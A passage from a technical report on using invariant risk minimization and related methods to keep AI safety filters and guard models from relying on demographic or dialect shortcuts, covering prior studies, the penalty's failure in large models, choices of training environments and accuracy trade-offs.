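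IRM would struggle with WildGuardMix. Every refusal to a harmful prompt in that dataset is harmless, so no way of splitting the data, whether by real or inferred environments, produces an environment in which such a refusal is harmful. Similarly, if a dialect appeared only in harmful prompts, no split would produce an environment in which it appeared in harmless ones, and the developer would first have to collect harmless prompts in that dialect.

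### Attempts at invariance so far

In the closest precedent for an invariant filter of chatbot output, *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments and used it to judge text written by GPT-3. They tested V-REx and two methods that make BERT's internal representations of texts similar across environments, but not IRMv1.

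They made some environments from the date of each comment or the number of identities it mentioned. They also proposed a form of environment inference called EviaN:

1. Corrupt each comment so that the real signs of toxicity disappear but the shortcuts remain, for example by scrambling the word order. Alternatively, keep only the metadata.
2. Train a classifier on the corrupted data.
3. Put comments with similar predictions in the same environment.

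Scrambling the comments addresses a weakness of EIIL, whose reference model may learn to detect abuse instead of the shortcut. But scrambling leaves insults intact, so the classifier in step 2 can still detect a lot of abuse.

In one controlled test, researchers added grammatical mistakes to toxic comments in the training data and to harmless comments in the test data. Accuracy was 6% with ERM and 16% with the strongest V-REx penalty, both far worse than guessing. On GPT-3's text, no method significantly beat ERM when the researchers used the training environments to choose the penalty's strength.

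V-REx with EviaN's metadata environments helped on one of two test sets when it was chosen using samples of GPT-3's text. The average loss fell from 1.02 to 0.69, but the F1 score rose only from 0.14 to 0.18 and varied widely between runs, so the filter remained poor at detecting toxic text. The study doesn't report false positive rates by group.

*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) applies a variant of IRM to language models themselves. Each environment has its own output layer on top of a shared network, and the model averages the layers' predictions. Training alternates between environments, updating the shared network and the current environment's layer at each step. This procedure replaces IRM's penalty, so there is no penalty weight λ to choose.

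They tested whether this could remove gender bias from two small models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. One environment contained ordinary Wikipedia text, and the other contained text with all gendered words swapped. They measured how strongly the models preferred "he" or "she" in sentences that gave no other clue to gender. Ordinary training needed equal amounts of original and swapped text to remove most of the bias. The invariant version did as well when there was a tenth as much swapped text as original text.

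This could help a developer who can produce only a few reliable swapped examples, but Peyrard and colleagues tested word prediction, not safety filtering.

Recent work on guard models mostly tries to make them give the same verdict on different versions of a text. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained six guard models to score paraphrases of a reply alike. For the larger Llama Guard 3, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on 44.5% of replies before this training and 24.7% after, averaged over three confidence ranges. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

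The results for unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, are less encouraging for speakers of minority dialects. Among replies that Llama Guard 3 had confidently rated safe, the share with at least one restyled version flagged as unsafe rose from 6.5% to 10.0% after training. For Granite Guardian, the share rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Training on ordinary paraphrases doesn't guarantee fewer false flags on unusual styles, so a developer would need to train on dialect versions too and test them separately.

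In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small guard model invariant to format. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations and records of agents' actions, and trained the model to represent all versions of a case alike. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, its F1 score was on average 45 points higher than before this training.

Reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, can also learn shortcuts. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested this with the task of picking the odd one out of five foods. A reward model trained on sets dominated by one category, such as fruit, learned to choose whatever didn't belong to that category, and often did no better than guessing on other sets. Adding unlabelled examples from the other sets to the training data corrected this. *Factored Causal Representation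 Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to make reward models rely less on a reply's length and style. Such methods might also work for dialect, which is partly a matter of style.

### Why the penalty fades in large models

IRMv1 detects a shortcut by the errors the shortcut causes on the training data. A large filter can memorise the exceptions to its shortcut, as a reference model can when it is trained for too long. The filter then makes no such errors, so IRMv1 cannot detect the shortcut.

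Suppose it gives every harmful training comment a logit of 7 and every harmless one a logit of −7. The score for a harmful comment is then about 0.9991. As in the section on inferring environments, each comment contributes (score − y) × logit to the gradient:

(0.9991 − 1) × 7 ≈ −0.006

A harmless comment contributes the same amount. Each forum's gradient is therefore about −0.006, and its square is about 0.00004. The two squares add up to a penalty of about 0.00008, compared with 0.0150 for the mention filter in the two-forum example. The penalty is almost zero, but the model may still use the shortcut on new comments, which it hasn't memorised.

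A larger λ doesn't solve this problem, because the model can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. At a logit of 10, the squared gradient is only about 0.0000002. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) also shows that IRMv1's penalty favours ever more confident classifiers once the model can separate the training examples perfectly.

Their main theorem also covers methods other than IRMv1. In certain linear problems with two environments, any method that fits all the training examples with some margin will almost certainly do no better than guessing in the worst environment. An invariant classifier exists in these problems, and a method that doesn't fit every example can find it. In simulations, IRMv1, V-REx and Group DRO beat ERM when there were few features, but lost their advantage as the number of features grew and the methods began to fit the training data perfectly.

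Fine-tuned guard models may memorise their training data, which would weaken the invariance penalty, since they can have billions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. Developers often stop training before a model has memorised everything, which would preserve some of the penalty. They can check for memorisation by comparing the loss on training examples with the loss on new examples from the same environment.

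Several remedies limit what the model can memorise:

- **Train only the last layer.** Grunenwald and colleagues did this in the experiments where IRM worked well. Their model described each text with 768 numbers, and the book-review data contained 80,000 training examples, far too many for one layer to memorise. A larger model uses thousands of numbers per text, so even its last layer could memorise a small dataset.
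- **Apply the invariance condition in a second stage.** Wald and colleagues first train a separate classifier for each environment, then learn how to combine their outputs under an invariance condition. With two environments, the second stage has only two weights to learn. On bird photographs, adding a fairness penalty at this stage reduced the gap in miss rates by an average of 20%, however large the model was.
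- **Use fewer features.** Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, restrict the network to a sparse set of features and report gains of up to 29% over earlier methods.
- **Average over many classifiers.** Lin et al. (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM became much worse with a slightly larger model or less data. They compute the penalty over a range of plausible classifiers, which is harder to satisfy by memorising.
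- **Remove the shortcut before training the last layer.** *GRIT* (2025) uses pairs of examples that should get the same prediction. It estimates how a model's description changes within the pairs, then removes that part of the description. For a filter, the pairs could be sentences with swapped identity words, which again requires a list of words.

For a guard model, training only the last layer is the easiest remedy to try first, because it is cheap.

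### Which environments could a company use?

Useful environments differ in how strongly a cue to a social group predicts harm, but not in what counts as harm. The table gives a rough assessment of six candidates.

| Environment | Would a demographic shortcut vary? | Would harm mean the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Probably | Only after relabelling under one policy |
| Product | Probably, because users and topics differ | Only if the products share a policy |
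| Time | Yes, for instance around news events | Yes, between policy changes |
| Language | Probably | Doubtful, because insults and identity words don't translate exactly |
| Policy version | Not much, if the texts stay the same | No |
| Annotator pool | Yes, if annotators treat groups differently | Not strictly, because their standards differ |

Data sources can differ a lot even after relabelling. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned guard models on seven of their nine sources and tested them on the other two. The F1 score for unsafe content fell from 91.3 to 36.9 for Qwen3Guard-8B and from 90.5 to 66.1 for Llama Guard 3. Different labelling rules can't explain the whole drop, because the labels followed one list of harms. The sources also differ in format, topic and probably the amount of harm, so IRM might discard useful signs of harm along with a demographic shortcut.

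Treating products as environments raises similar problems. A coding assistant and a general chatbot may share a policy, but the coding assistant provides few examples for comparison if its users rarely mention identity. Languages differ even more, although a multilingual model may represent equivalent words in similar ways. When Peyrard and colleagues used English and Farsi Wikipedia as environments, invariant training improved word prediction in both languages.

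Policy versions are a poor choice of environments because they change the definition of harm on purpose. IRM would tend to discard whatever the versions treat differently, including features that matter under the current policy. Annotator pools can help expose rating bias, as in the dialect example in the fairness section. When language models assign the labels, each model could be treated as a separate annotator.

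Time is the best candidate, as it was among the metadata considered for ZIN, provided the developer stays within one product and one policy version. The developer could compare fixed periods or give the dates to ZIN as side information.

Developers can also build environments. Cheng et al. (2026) did this for reasoning problems in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, because ordinary datasets aren't divided into suitable groups. For a guard model, developers could write the same harmless and harmful requests in several dialects and vary the share of harmful ones in each. They would need to know which dialects to include, and someone would have to check that the meaning stays the same across dialects.

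### When identity is real evidence of harm

Reducing false flags can let more abuse through. In the two-forum example, the ERM filter catches every harmful comment that mentions the group, while the invariant filter misses 25% of them. The invariant filter catches much more of the other abuse, but people in the group would see more attacks on themselves.

An identity word can also be part of what makes a text harmful. A vague threat may become credible when the writer names a particular mosque, and a slur is often strong evidence of abuse by itself. Suppose 95% of posts with a certain slur are abusive on a general forum, but only 40% are on a forum where members of the group have reclaimed it. If the representation doesn't capture who is using the slur and how, IRM will give the slur less weight on both forums because its link to abuse differs between them, and the filter may then miss abuse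 on the general forum.

IRM can keep some information about identity. A good representation can distinguish a neutral mention of a group from an attack on it, and the attack may be an equally reliable sign of harm in every environment. Training only the last layer, a remedy for memorisation, limits the filter to distinctions the rest of the network already makes, so it could make the filter miss more harm.

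In Grunenwald and colleagues' experiment with actors' names inserted into film reviews, accuracy on reviews without the names fell from 75.9% to 71.6% at λ = 100. This is the closest measurement of how much accuracy a safety filter might lose, but it doesn't show how many slurs or threats the filter would miss. A developer could measure that with sentences that are harmful only because they target a group, like OpenAI's templates, and reject any λ at which the filter misses too many.

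### Filters for biology and computer security

Misuse filters are meant to detect dangerous requests in fields such as biology or computer security. Their most likely shortcuts are technical terms, because a word like "pathogen" appears in both dangerous requests and ordinary coursework. Choi and colleagues reduced this risk by generating harmful and harmless prompts about similar technical subjects. A filter could still learn a demographic shortcut. For instance, if the harmful examples came mainly from people writing in a second language, it could treat unidiomatic English as a warning sign.

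IRM could help if that link varied between products or periods, but the definition of misuse may also change. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August 2026, some requests that had counted as harmful no longer did. Data from before and after that change would be unsuitable as environments unless the company relabelled the older requests.

Missing harmful content is also more serious here. One missed request for help with a biological weapon could matter more than thousands of false flags, so a company may not accept even a small loss of accuracy to gain invariance. It could instead make false flags less disruptive, for example by sending flagged requests to a less capable model, and separately check whether harmless requests from some groups get flagged more often.
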